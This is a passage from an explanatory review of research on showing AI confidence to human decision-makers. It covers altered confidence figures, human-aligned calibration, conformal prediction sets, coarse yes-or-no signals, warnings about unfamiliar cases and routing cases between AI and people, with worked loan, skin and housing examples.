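The recommended answer stays the same, and only its confidence changes. In a new experiment with 50 US participants per task, people who saw the altered confidence improved more on nearly all tasks than those who saw the original. In a further UK test on paintings and cities, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the altered confidence.

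One objection is that inflating the figure is dishonest, because someone who sees 86% will assume that such answers are right 86% of the time, when the real rate is 70%. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is currently unsuitable for practical use. They suggest that a higher figure can work as a nudge, because a person who sees 70% may not appreciate how strong that evidence is.

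The lending example shows how such a nudge could backfire. The alteration never turns a "no" into a "yes", so it doesn't directly harm someone who only wants the likelier answer. But the lender needs a chance of repayment above 80%, and an applicant at 70% now appears at 86%. The loan seems to be worth +0.32 on average but is actually worth −0.5. Developers could account for the lender's costs when they choose the alteration, as Vodrahalli and colleagues note, but a lender with different costs might then need a different figure for the same applicant.

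The method also depends on predictions of how users will behave, and those predictions may be wrong. The researchers assumed that people's behaviour would not change during the experiment, and participants got no feedback on individual questions. Users who see outcomes may notice that the figures are too high and start to discount them, which would undo the benefit. They may even stop trusting the figures altogether. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two studies, because the earlier one did not cover effects over time.

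The UK results show that the alteration can work in a second country on two of the same tasks, but not that it would work for experts or with much weaker advice. In simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 percentage points with 85% accurate advice to 0.7 points with 75% accurate advice. If accuracy drops further on unfamiliar cases, the alteration may make people rely on the model more when they should rely on it less.

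In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) warn against distorted confidence when the stakes are high. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice, but by only 2 points when it didn't. People often accepted wrong advice labelled high confidence, and mostly rejected right advice labelled low confidence if their own first answer was wrong.

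This experiment shows that misleading labels are harmful, but it doesn't directly test the altered figures. Fregosi and colleagues counted advice as well calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. By the usual definition, a calibrated model is still wrong in one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The 20-point gain therefore comes from cases in which the label was high for right advice and low for wrong advice, and a calibrated model can't guarantee that every time.

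### Fitting the figure to the user's own confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure can be hard to combine with what the user already believes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that in some situations a sensible person can't reach the best decisions with calibrated figures. Here, a sensible person who would approve a loan at one level of confidence would also approve it if the model's confidence, their own, or both were higher.

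A made-up set of 300 past loans shows how this can happen. The model gave each applicant a figure of 90% or 70%, and the loan officer had already formed a favourable or doubtful view of each one.

| Model's figure | Officer's view | Applicants | Repaid | Total result of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Favourable | 160 | 152 (95%) | +120 |
| 90% | Doubtful | 40 | 28 (70%) | −20 |
| 70% | Favourable | 50 | 28 (56%) | −60 |
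| 70% | Doubtful | 50 | 42 (84%) | +10 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 180 of the 200 applicants with a figure of 90% repaid, as did 70 of the 100 with a figure of 70%. The officer's view is also informative, since 86% of the applicants the officer favoured repaid, compared with 78% of the others.

The best policy is to approve the applicants in the first and last rows, for a total of +130. But this means approving applicants whom both the model and the officer rated low while declining some whom one of them rated high, which no sensible officer would do without seeing this table. An officer who treats higher confidence as a better reason to lend can earn at most +120, by approving only the applicants in the first row.

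Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence figures human-aligned if such reversals don't occur. If the model and the user are both at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the outcome must be at least as common in the first group. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the figure separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the model would show 95%, 70%, 56% and 84% for the four rows. Unlike the raised figures, these match how often the outcome occurs, and the officer could approve everyone above 80%.

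*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in a later experiment with a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability that it was red and could revise their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which 21 cards to show, so that people's own impressions fitted the AI's figures better in some groups than in others.

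Better alignment went with better decisions. When their first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the worst-aligned group. For a fourth group, the researchers kept the same kind of card selection as in the worst-aligned group but corrected the AI's figures using data from 302 other people. The correction made people only about 2 points more likely to end up with the best guess.

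The smaller number is more relevant to a designer, who can usually change the confidence figure but not the information that gave users their first impression. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from a finer correction or more data, but they did not test this in the experiment.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use a model. A loan officer with 5 levels of personal confidence, using a model with 20 possible figures, would have 100 combinations to learn about. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment, the best policy needs only five cut-offs, one for each level of the officer's confidence. For instance, the officer might need to see 90% before approving a loan they doubt, but only 70% for one they favour.

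The paper measures the difference by regret, the total loss over T decisions compared with always following the best policy. Without alignment, even the best learning method can have an expected regret that grows in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H is the number of levels of the person's confidence and B is the number of possible model figures. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps expected regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many figures the model uses. In tests on data from two earlier experiments, including the card game, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even when alignment was imperfect.

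These results are about algorithms, and people may learn differently. The proofs also assume that the decision-maker always finds out what would have happened under the other choice, but a lender can't find out whether an applicant it declined would have repaid.

Fitting figures to users also has practical drawbacks. The software needs the user's own confidence level before it can show a figure, and developers need enough past outcomes for every combination of model figure and user confidence. A new officer may mean something different by "doubtful", and the correction would then be wrong for that officer. The correction also depends on past applicants. If a lender starts to receive applications from newly self-employed people and has no records of such applicants, it can't know how often they will repay when the model's figure is 90% and the officer is doubtful.

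## Showing a set of answers or a coarser signal instead

Instead of a single percentage, a designer can show a prediction set, which lists several possible answers, or a coarser signal, which has only a few levels, such as "yes" and "no". Developers build both from past cases with known answers, so both can mislead when a new case is unlike those past cases.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

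Conformal prediction is a method for building prediction sets from any model that scores its possible answers. The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and then follows three steps:

1. Take n held-out cases with known answers, and note the probability the model gave to the right answer in each.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest. The threshold is the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
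3. For a new case, list every answer whose probability is at least as high as the threshold.

Suppose the skin model gave the right answer these probabilities for nine held-out photographs: 97%, 94%, 90%, 85%, 78%, 64%, 41%, 15% and 5%. With α = 20%, the threshold is the value in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 15%. The photograph from the earlier example, with 76.6% for mole, 17.1% for wart and 6.3% for melanoma, gets the set "mole or wart". If the developer wants an error rate of 10%, the threshold drops to 5% and the set also includes melanoma. A photograph with 96% for mole, 3% for wart and 1% for melanoma gets "mole" alone at either threshold.

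The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the new photograph and the nine others come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any of the ten places when they are ranked from highest to lowest by the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With the 15% threshold, the set omits the right answer only if the new photograph comes ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model will produce long sets. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 held-out cases, because with fewer, even a threshold set at the lowest of their probabilities would omit the right answer more than 5% of the time.

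The guarantee assumes that a new photograph is equally likely to take any of the ten places, which is not true of unfamiliar cases. Photographs from a clinic with a worse camera may get lower probabilities for their right answers, and will then come ninth or tenth more than 20% of the time. The software still builds the sets the same way, so nothing on the screen shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

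The same thing happens with numbers, where the set becomes a range. Say the estate agency tests its line on five more ordinary flats, and the largest error is 15,000 euros. By the same reasoning, the price of a sixth ordinary flat will be within 15,000 euros of the line with a probability of at least 5/6, or 83%. For the flat of 250 square metres, the range would be 1,035,000 to 1,065,000 euros. Even if that flat is worth 700,000 euros, the clerk might well find the range more convincing than a single figure.

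Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across all cases. Like the overall calibration error, it can therefore hide poor results on a small group of unfamiliar cases.

### Sets and ranked answers on distorted photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested whether prediction sets help people more than the usual displays. They recruited 600 US adults, who each labelled 16 photographs and earned a bonus of 25 cents per right answer. Participants chose from 1,000 possible labels, which they could search by keyword or category. One group had no AI. The others saw either the model's top answer, its top ten answers in order, or a prediction set built to contain the right label 95% of the time. The first two displays included probabilities, while the set only listed its labels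 in order of confidence.

Each person saw four ordinary photographs and twelve that the researchers had made unfamiliar to the model by adding heavy blur, snow or frost. The researchers also classed each photograph as easy or hard based on the model's performance, not people's. A photograph counted as easy if the model gave the right label a probability of at least about 49%.

On easy unfamiliar photographs, people who saw one answer were right 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for ten answers and 79.5% for sets. The single answer was always right for these photographs, so people only had to accept it. People with sets had to find the right label in a list that averaged 5 labels for half the photographs and 28 for the other half. Ten answers did better than sets even where the sets averaged only five labels, so length can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that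 the probabilities beside the ten answers made it easier to choose.

Results for the hard unfamiliar photographs were very different. The researchers split these photographs by the number of labels in their sets, which averaged 30 in the shorter half and 91 in the longer half. The table shows how often people were right and how often the display included the right label.

| Display | Shorter sets: people right | Shorter sets: right label shown | Longer sets: people right | Longer sets: right label shown |
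|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | – | 52.2% | – |
| One answer | 16.9% | 0% | 40.9% | 10% |
| Ten answers | 36.3% | 60% | 30.1% | 20% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% | 90% |

In the shorter half, people did better the more often the display included the right label. The single answer was wrong every time, and people who saw it did worse than people with no AI. Most people had little idea what these photographs showed, so even a list of 30 labels could be useful, since it usually included the right one.

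The photographs with longer sets were easier for people, who got more than half of them right without help, though Zhang and colleagues could not say why. Bad suggestions could therefore do more harm here. The list of ten seldom included the right label, and people who saw it did worst, probably because they picked from the list instead of relying on their own judgment. People who saw a single wrong answer seem to have given up on it sooner. Across the whole task, 60% of the people shown a single answer reported using the tree of label categories to find a better match, compared with less than 30% in each of the other AI groups. On these photographs, people did just as well without sets as with them.

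People also did worse with long sets on ordinary photographs. When the model did poorly on these photographs, people with sets were right 74.2% of the time if the sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% if they averaged 51. For 60% of the wrong answers people with sets gave on ordinary photographs, the set included the right label.

Over all the unfamiliar photographs, people were right 63% of the time with sets, 59% with either ranked display (one answer or ten) and 38% with no AI. On ordinary photographs, sets (73%) were no better than one answer (74%) or ten (76%). Users did not seem to notice any advantage from sets. When asked what they would pay to use their display again, they offered an average of $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for ten answers and $1.70 for one.

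### Limits of artificial distortion

The sets in this experiment were better than sets for unfamiliar photographs usually are. They contained the right label for 90% of the hard unfamiliar photographs that participants saw. Zhang and colleagues also measured how the model and the sets performed on 25,000 photographs with each kind of distortion.

| Photographs | Top answer right | Right label in the set |
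|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 82% | 96% |
| Out of focus | 52% | 91% |
| Snow | 51% | 86% |
| Frost | 43% | 76% |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 73% |
| Seen through rough glass | 29% | 72% |

For every distortion in the table, the sets contained the right label less often than the guaranteed 95%. These figures include photographs where the top answer was right, and a set will nearly always contain that answer. When the top answer was wrong, which is when people most need a set, the sets contained the right label only about 61% of the time for rough glass ((72 − 29) / 71) and 56% for zoom blur. With sets this poor, the advantage over ten ranked answers might shrink or disappear.

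Sets got longer as the photographs got worse. For hard photographs, the median length rose from 15 labels without distortion to 63 with rough glass, so an unusually long set can be a sign that the prediction is unreliable. But sets get longer only if the model spreads its probability over many answers. An overconfident network, like the one that mistook house numbers for animals and vehicles, can produce a short set of wrong answers.

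The correct label for a photograph with added blur or snow is also still among the 1,000 the model can choose from, but if someone uploads a picture of a coffee stain to the skin model, no set of its labels can contain the right answer. Heavy blur makes a photograph harder to identify for people as well as for the model. A doctor, however, may have no trouble reading an X-ray from a new type of scanner that misleads the software, and may then be better off without a list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues propose testing situations where only the AI gets worse.

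A designer could also make users choose from the set. An experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, described by Zhang and colleagues, suggests that this leads to more accurate decisions than a free choice when the model is well calibrated. But on the photographs seen through rough glass, users restricted to the set could be right at most 72% of the time.

### When less detail leads to better decisions

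A list of possible answers isn't useful for a yes-or-no decision, but a designer can still simplify the model's probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 US loan specialists who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each approved or declined 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. An AI model trained on records from the lender Home Credit estimated the probability of repayment. In three conditions, specialists saw only whether this probability was above a threshold.

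| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that a 50% threshold would work best. In their theory, the best threshold is the probability at which someone who knew only the AI's prediction would switch from declining to approving. That was 50% here because the bonus was the same for a correct approval and a correct refusal. For the lender described earlier, it would be 80%. The other two thresholds did no better than showing the full probability, so simplifying the signal is not enough if the threshold is wrong.

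People can decide better with less information because they don't combine information well. The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application, although the AI had already used everything in it. In an invented example, the AI's probability is the true chance of repayment, and a specialist averages it with their own estimate and approves anyone for whom the result is above 50%. Applicants with a "yes" from the AI have an average repayment chance of 75%, and those with a "no" have 30%. The specialist knows these averages and uses them when the AI's exact figure is hidden.

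| Specialist's own estimate | AI's probability | Decision with the probability | Decision with "yes" or "no" | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | Decline (47.5%) | Approve (57.5%) | Approve |
| 60% | 45% | Approve (52.5%) | Decline (45%) | Decline |
| 20% | 95% | Approve (57.5%) | Decline (47.5%) | Approve |

In the first two rows, the AI's probability is too close to 50% to change the specialist's mind. A plain "yes" or "no" is more persuasive because the AI gives the same answer in much stronger cases. In the third row, the AI's very high probability would have persuaded the specialist, but a plain "yes" doesn't show how high it is. Coarsening helps overall if there are more cases like the first two than like the third.

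Specialists would have made the correct decision 82% of the time by always following the AI at the 50% threshold. Even with the best display, they were correct much less often than that. The AI had all the information they had, so they had nothing to add. But a loan officer with information the AI lacked would need to see whether the AI's probability was 51% or 99%.

The experiment did not include unfamiliar applicants, and for them the same mechanism could do harm. If the model predicts a 55% chance for an applicant whose true chance is 35%, a specialist who sees the figure may still decline, but a "yes" makes the advice look stronger than it is.

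Coarser signals don't always lead to better decisions than exact probabilities either, but they can work about as well. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), US adults judged whether statements were true, with and without probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They were right 68.9% of the time with no AI, 72.3% when they saw the exact probability, and 72.5% when they saw one of only three values (24%, 57% or 81%), each the average for a range of probabilities.

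The fact-checkers in one experiment could look things up online, so they had information that the AI lacked, but the loan specialists in the other had no such information. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people's accuracy changed fairly steadily within each of the three ranges, so replacing the exact probabilities in each range with their average lost very little. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests a more general limit by showing that biased reasoning is hardest to correct this way in decisions where information is most valuable.

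### Probabilities in weather forecasts

Research on weather forecasts suggests that designers should sometimes show probabilities to lay users, even if people handle them badly. Much of this research uses a game about salting roads, which Roulston, Bolton and colleagues introduced in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes a version with 304 students. On each of 120 simulated winter days, the students could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Everyone saw a forecast of that night's lowest temperature, and some also saw the chance of frost.

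Salting pays if the chance of frost is at least 17%, because 1,000 / 6,000 is 16.7%. Even with a forecast of 34°F (about 1°C), the chance of 32°F or below is about 25% if forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3°F. Leaving the road unsalted then costs an average of $1,500. If the standard deviation is 6°F, the same forecast means a chance of about 37%, so people can't judge the risk of frost from the forecast temperature alone.

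In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) cites 2012 and 2013 experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people made better weather decisions when they had probabilities. LeClerc reaches the same conclusion from a series of experiments, but adds that some ways of expressing uncertainty worked better than others, depending on the situation.

Showing a probability works less well when the probability is small. In an earlier version of the game, by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn, seeing the chance of frost did not help people on days when it was low but still high enough to justify salting. A 20% chance sounds too low to act on. For a decision like this, a designer could show the probability alongside the threshold above which acting is worthwhile. Just telling people what to do may not work, at least in emergencies. LeClerc cites a survey in which only 33% of respondents from New York's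 low-lying evacuation zone had left before Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

With a standard deviation of 3°F, the forecast of 34°F becomes a range of about 30 to 38°F, which should contain the actual temperature 80% of the time. A gardener, a driver and a road manager can all use this range to see how cold it might get, even if different temperatures matter to them. But it doesn't show the road manager that the chance of frost is 25%. If everyone faces the same decision, giving the probability of the outcome that matters is more direct.

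People without statistical training can use a probability, including one from an AI, when it is reliable, the costs are clear and they learn the result soon afterwards. In the weather experiments, the students learned the actual temperature after every decision, and the probabilities matched how often frost occurred. LeClerc doubled the average forecast error on some days but recalculated the chance of frost to match. A model's confidence often doesn't adjust in this way on unfamiliar cases, so the experiments are good evidence for showing lay users reliable probabilities, but not for showing them a model's confidence in such cases.

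### Choosing a display

The best display depends on what users can add to the model's advice and on how well the model performs on the kind of case in front of them.

| Situation | Display to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model is nearly always right on this kind of case | One answer | People follow it when the cases change |
| There are many possible answers, and users can recognise the right one when they see it | Prediction set, if it is short | The set omits the right answer, or users overlook it |
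| Users make a yes-or-no decision and know little that the model doesn't | "Yes" or "no", with a threshold based on the costs of each error | Weak advice looks strong |
| Users have information of their own, or face different costs | Probability | Users give it too little weight, or ignore small chances |
| Users need a number, and each has a different limit in mind | Range | The range is too narrow for unfamiliar cases |

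It may be better to show no prediction when the sets contain dozens of labels and people do reasonably well alone, as with half of the hard distorted photographs.

Developers can sometimes restore the guarantee for a set or range in a new setting. A clinic with a new camera can collect photographs with known diagnoses and calculate a new threshold from those alone, without changing the model. The guarantee then applies to later photographs from the same camera and the same mix of patients. With only 19 photographs, a 95% set must use as its threshold the lowest probability the model gave to any of the 19 correct diagnoses, so one odd photograph could make every set very long. A few hundred photographs would give a steadier threshold. If the model performs badly with the new camera, the sets will still be long, but they will contain the right diagnosis at the promised rate.

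## Warning users about unfamiliar cases, or routing them to a person

When a clinic buys a new camera, it knows that all its photographs have changed. More often, unfamiliar cases arrive one at a time among ordinary ones. If software can detect these cases, a designer can flag each one with a warning, hide the model's prediction, or send the case to a person who decides without the prediction.

### Similar adjustments for ordinary and unusual cases

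People can adjust a model's numerical prediction instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Adjustments should generally be larger for unusual cases, where the model may be further off. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira, Balakrishnan and Tong suspected that people adjust predictions for ordinary and unusual cases by amounts that are too similar, and tested this in the three experiments in *Warnings and Endorsements*.

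Suppose, for example, that prices have fallen, so the agency's line now predicts prices that are 10,000 euros too high for ordinary flats and 110,000 euros too high for very large ones. A clerk who handles only one of these kinds of flat can learn how much to take off. A clerk who handles both and always takes off 60,000 euros is wrong by 50,000 euros every time.

The first experiment measured how far people's final predictions were from the best possible ones. People who saw a mix of ordinary and unusual cases were 143% to 176% further away than people who saw only one kind. Those who saw only unusual cases did much better, so people in the mixed group struggled because they had to treat the two kinds differently, not because the unusual cases were too hard in themselves.

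In the second experiment, people saw a warning when a case's input values were unusual, an endorsement when they were ordinary, or both kinds of message.

| Messages | Reduction in distance from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Warnings on unusual cases | 35% |
| Endorsements of ordinary cases | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

These are large gains for a short message, but they don't solve the whole problem. If the same reductions applied to the distances in the first experiment, people who got both messages would still be 1.2 to 1.4 times as far from the best prediction as people who saw only one kind of case.

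Adding endorsements to the warnings helped further, which suggests that people don't reliably infer that a case without a warning is ordinary. But a user could easily take an endorsement to mean that the prediction is right, when it only confirms that the inputs are familiar. The elderly heart patients would have received endorsements because their details looked ordinary, even though the formula greatly overstated their risk.

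The third experiment added cases with values just outside the range of the training data, and the messages still helped. This is reassuring because a yes-or-no warning looks the same for a flat of 105 square metres as for one of 250, although the line's estimate is probably much more accurate for the smaller flat. A designer could distinguish the two cases by showing the numbers, as in "Largest flat in the records: 100 m². This flat: 250 m²."

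The warning should also make clear that the model has not accounted for what is unusual about the case. In the New York experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who couldn't see the model's workings apparently assumed that it took the unusual combination of rooms into account. Someone who assumes this may read "This flat is unusual" and still see no reason to change the price. Saying "The model has no data on flats like this" should make that mistake less likely.

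### Flags on predictions with low confidence

Warnings don't always have a measurable effect. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022) gave radiologists alerts when a model's confidence was unusually high or low. It found no evidence that the alerts changed the accuracy of their decisions, whether or not the model was right. An alert may have added little to a confidence figure that was already very high or very low. The radiologists' first answers were also correct on average. They showed no clear preference for an assistant with alerts, although people in an earlier part of the study had reacted well to the alerts.

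Harris and colleagues examined whether the reason for a flag matters. They recruited 130 US adults on Mechanical Turk to check a model that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. Participants saw 15 photographs at a time for 18 seconds, and could change any label to "cat", "dog" or "other". Each time, five of the labels were wrong. Those five photographs had yellow borders, which meant confidence below 80%, and the other ten had green borders. Participants started with a bonus of $5 and lost 25 cents for each photograph whose final label was wrong.

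All participants knew the model had learned to recognise only cats and dogs. For one group, the model made errors only on other small mammals, such as squirrels, and for the other group, only on cats and dogs.

| | Errors on other animals | Errors on cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Average time to correct an error | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Rating of how clear the model's workings were (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 2.85 |

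People who saw the model fail on animals it had not been trained on found it easier to understand than the other group did. One of them wrote that the model did well on cats and dogs but "was lost when other animals were involved". People in the other group had to guess at causes such as the lighting, the angle or the breed. The two groups did not clearly differ in how well they thought the model performed or in how willing they were to rely on it.

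The first group's lower score is harder to explain. Harris and colleagues suggest that these people became complacent because the flags caught every unfamiliar animal, or that they traded accuracy for speed. Complacency is a weak explanation, because the score counted only corrected errors and the flags marked all of them, so a person who looked only at yellow borders could have scored five out of five. Haste fits better, since someone who feels sure what the yellow borders mean may work through them too quickly and miss one. But the difference was only a third of an error per screen, and the researchers warn that it could be due to chance.

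Both groups had flags, so the experiment can't show whether flags are better than no flags. The comments do show that perfect flags didn't persuade everyone to rely on them. Many participants also checked the photographs with green borders, and one complained that having to check every box "defeats the purpose of the algorithm".

People also don't need a flag for a squirrel, because anyone can see that it is neither a cat nor a dog. A flag is more informative when a case looks ordinary to them, as with the young defendants described earlier.

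### The arithmetic of false alarms

Every yellow border in that experiment marked a real error. Detectors used in practice miss some unfamiliar cases and flag some familiar ones. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases, of which 50 are unfamiliar. Its detector flags 80% of the unfamiliar cases and 10% of the familiar ones.

| Cases | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 10 | 50 |
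| Familiar | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings (30%) are right because unfamiliar cases are rare here, as illness is in the general practice example. If 200 of the 1,000 cases were unfamiliar, the same detector would give 240 warnings, and 67% of them would be right. A buyer who knows only that a detector "catches 80%, with 10% false alarms" therefore can't tell how often its warnings will be right.

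Developers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar cases. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of familiar cases but caught only half of the unfamiliar ones, the office would get about 35 warnings, 72% of them right. It would get no warning on 25 unfamiliar cases, up from 10.

A correct warning doesn't mean that the prediction is wrong, either. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the model is right in 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. With the original threshold, it is wrong in 15% of the cases with a warning and 5% of those without. Flagged predictions have nearly three times the usual risk of error, but 85% of them are right. Rejecting them all improves a user's decisions only if the user is right in more than 85% of those cases without the model.

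A better response is to check the flagged cases, if checking is worth the cost. Suppose a check costs 20 euros and always reveals the right answer. Checking a case with a warning pays if a wrong decision costs more than about 130 euros (20 / 0.154), and checking one without a warning pays if it costs more than about 370 euros (20 / 0.054). The warnings are therefore useful only if an error costs between 130 and 370 euros. Below that range the office should ignore them, and above it the office should check every case. This assumes that the model does as well on wrongly flagged cases as on other familiar ones, which is probably optimistic, because detectors tend to flag cases near the edge of the training data.

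Little direct evidence shows how users respond when most warnings about unfamiliar cases are false. The closest example comes from Lai and colleagues, who installed a model that reported toxic comments in a community on the discussion site Reddit. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments. This is an anecdote about one community, and the model detected toxic comments, not unfamiliar cases, but it shows that people may abandon a tool instead of learning to discount its reports.

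The betting game described earlier provides some indirect evidence. A few right answers given with low confidence, which resemble false warnings, made people earn less on later questions.

### Withholding the prediction

Withholding a prediction prevents users from following it, whereas they can ignore a warning. In selective prediction, a model answers only some cases to lower its error rate on those it answers. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a process in which software obtains the model's prediction, uses the model's score to decide whether to pass the case to a person, and then chooses what to tell that person about the prediction and the decision to pass it on. The paper argues that developers have to test the combined accuracy of the model and real people, because people's answers may depend on what the software tells them.

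*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the idea on clinicians treating simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI gave a separate prediction for each of three possible causes, and a patient could have more than one. In the selective version, the software hid potentially harmful predictions, told the clinicians that the AI had abstained on those causes, and asked them to decide for themselves.

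Hiding these predictions reduced the overall harm from following bad advice, but clinicians more often left a condition untreated. They may have given less thought to a cause without a prediction, or assumed that the cause was absent. A designer therefore has to consider which error is worse. If a missed treatment is much more dangerous than an unnecessary one, fewer errors in total could still mean more harm to patients.

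The researchers also assumed the software could identify potentially harmful predictions, to isolate the clinicians' response. With the imperfect detector in the example above, the office would hide 135 predictions, 114 of them correct.

Some systems can also ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) considers language models that can make a diagnosis, request more facts about the patient or hand the case to a clinician. Asking helps when someone has left out a symptom or a test result, but it can't fix a gap in the training data. More detail about the 250-square-metre flat, for example, wouldn't correct the agency's line for flats of that size. The paper also cites earlier research showing that a model that diagnoses well doesn't necessarily recognise when to abstain.

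### Rules that users set in advance

Users can also decide, before any cases arrive, where to rely on a model. Lai and colleagues call this conditional delegation. It suits work with many decisions and low stakes, such as moderating online comments, where nobody has time to consider a warning on each case.

The researchers used a model that had learned to recognise toxic comments from 70,000 Wikipedia comments. They recruited 240 people on Mechanical Turk to write rules for reporting toxic comments. Half worked with new Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments, which were unfamiliar to the model. Each rule was a keyword, and the system reported a comment only if it contained the keyword and the model classed it as toxic. Participants could search for a word, read the comments that contained it and see how the model had classed them. A comparison group worked without the model, and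 their rules reported every comment containing the keyword. Everyone had to submit at least ten rules and could earn a bonus for reporting toxic comments, with deductions for reporting harmless ones.

The measure of success was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. People's rules had higher precision than the model alone on both sites, and higher precision than the keyword rules without the model on Wikipedia. Some of the best keywords were ordinary words such as "you", because the model was good at distinguishing an insult from a plain form of address.

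On Reddit, the rules improved the model but did not outperform simple keyword rules. The model was too weak there for people's choices to compensate. Even among comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, only 58% were toxic. A few slurs were such reliable signs of toxicity that reporting every comment containing them worked about as well as consulting the model, and sometimes better.

The model's help could also lead people to create worse rules. One group saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model's decisions, and on Reddit their combined rules had lower precision than the keyword rules people created without the model. Lai and colleagues suggest that the list encouraged people to pick a common swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments. More than half of the people who saw the model's output for Reddit comments chose that word, but it was not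 among the ten most popular choices of people without the model.

These participants could judge the model because they could read a comment and tell whether it was toxic, but a clerk can't tell a flat's correct price by looking at it. When users can't check the answers, developers have to supply evidence of how accurate the model is. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases. In experiments with 225 participants on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, they found that such descriptions can make people and AI more accurate together. For a flat above 100 square metres, an accurate description would be that nobody has tested the line on flats of that size.

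### Dividing cases by the model's confidence

Software can decide which cases the AI handles and which go to a person, using the model's confidence in each case. The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues included the test of simplified probabilities described in the previous section, but its main aim was to find out which statements an AI should judge alone and which should go to people.

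Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement a probability x of being true. Following the AI is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers compared this probability with V(x), the share of such statements that people judge correctly when they see x. The AI should decide alone when the probability is higher than V(x), and people should decide in all other cases.

They estimated V(x) from the answers of 1,501 people, who judged 30 statements each. When the AI's probability was 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI, even though they could see its probability. The best policy was therefore to let people decide when the probability was between 33% and 69%, and let the AI decide otherwise. They then tested this policy and several others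 on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if it is confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI if it is confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI did better than giving them all to either one. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made no detectable difference. The division also cut the time people spent per statement from 45 to 20 seconds, averaged over all statements.

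People lost accuracy on the confident predictions because they responded to them too little. They could see the AI's probability, so anyone who weighed the evidence correctly would have done at least as well as the AI. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the shortfall almost entirely to overconfidence. People gave the AI's figure about the right weight but put too much trust in their own findings and beliefs. Of the statements they rated definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated definitely true, 16% were false. If this explanation is right, reassuring people about the AI's quality would not help much, because they need to become less sure of their own judgment.

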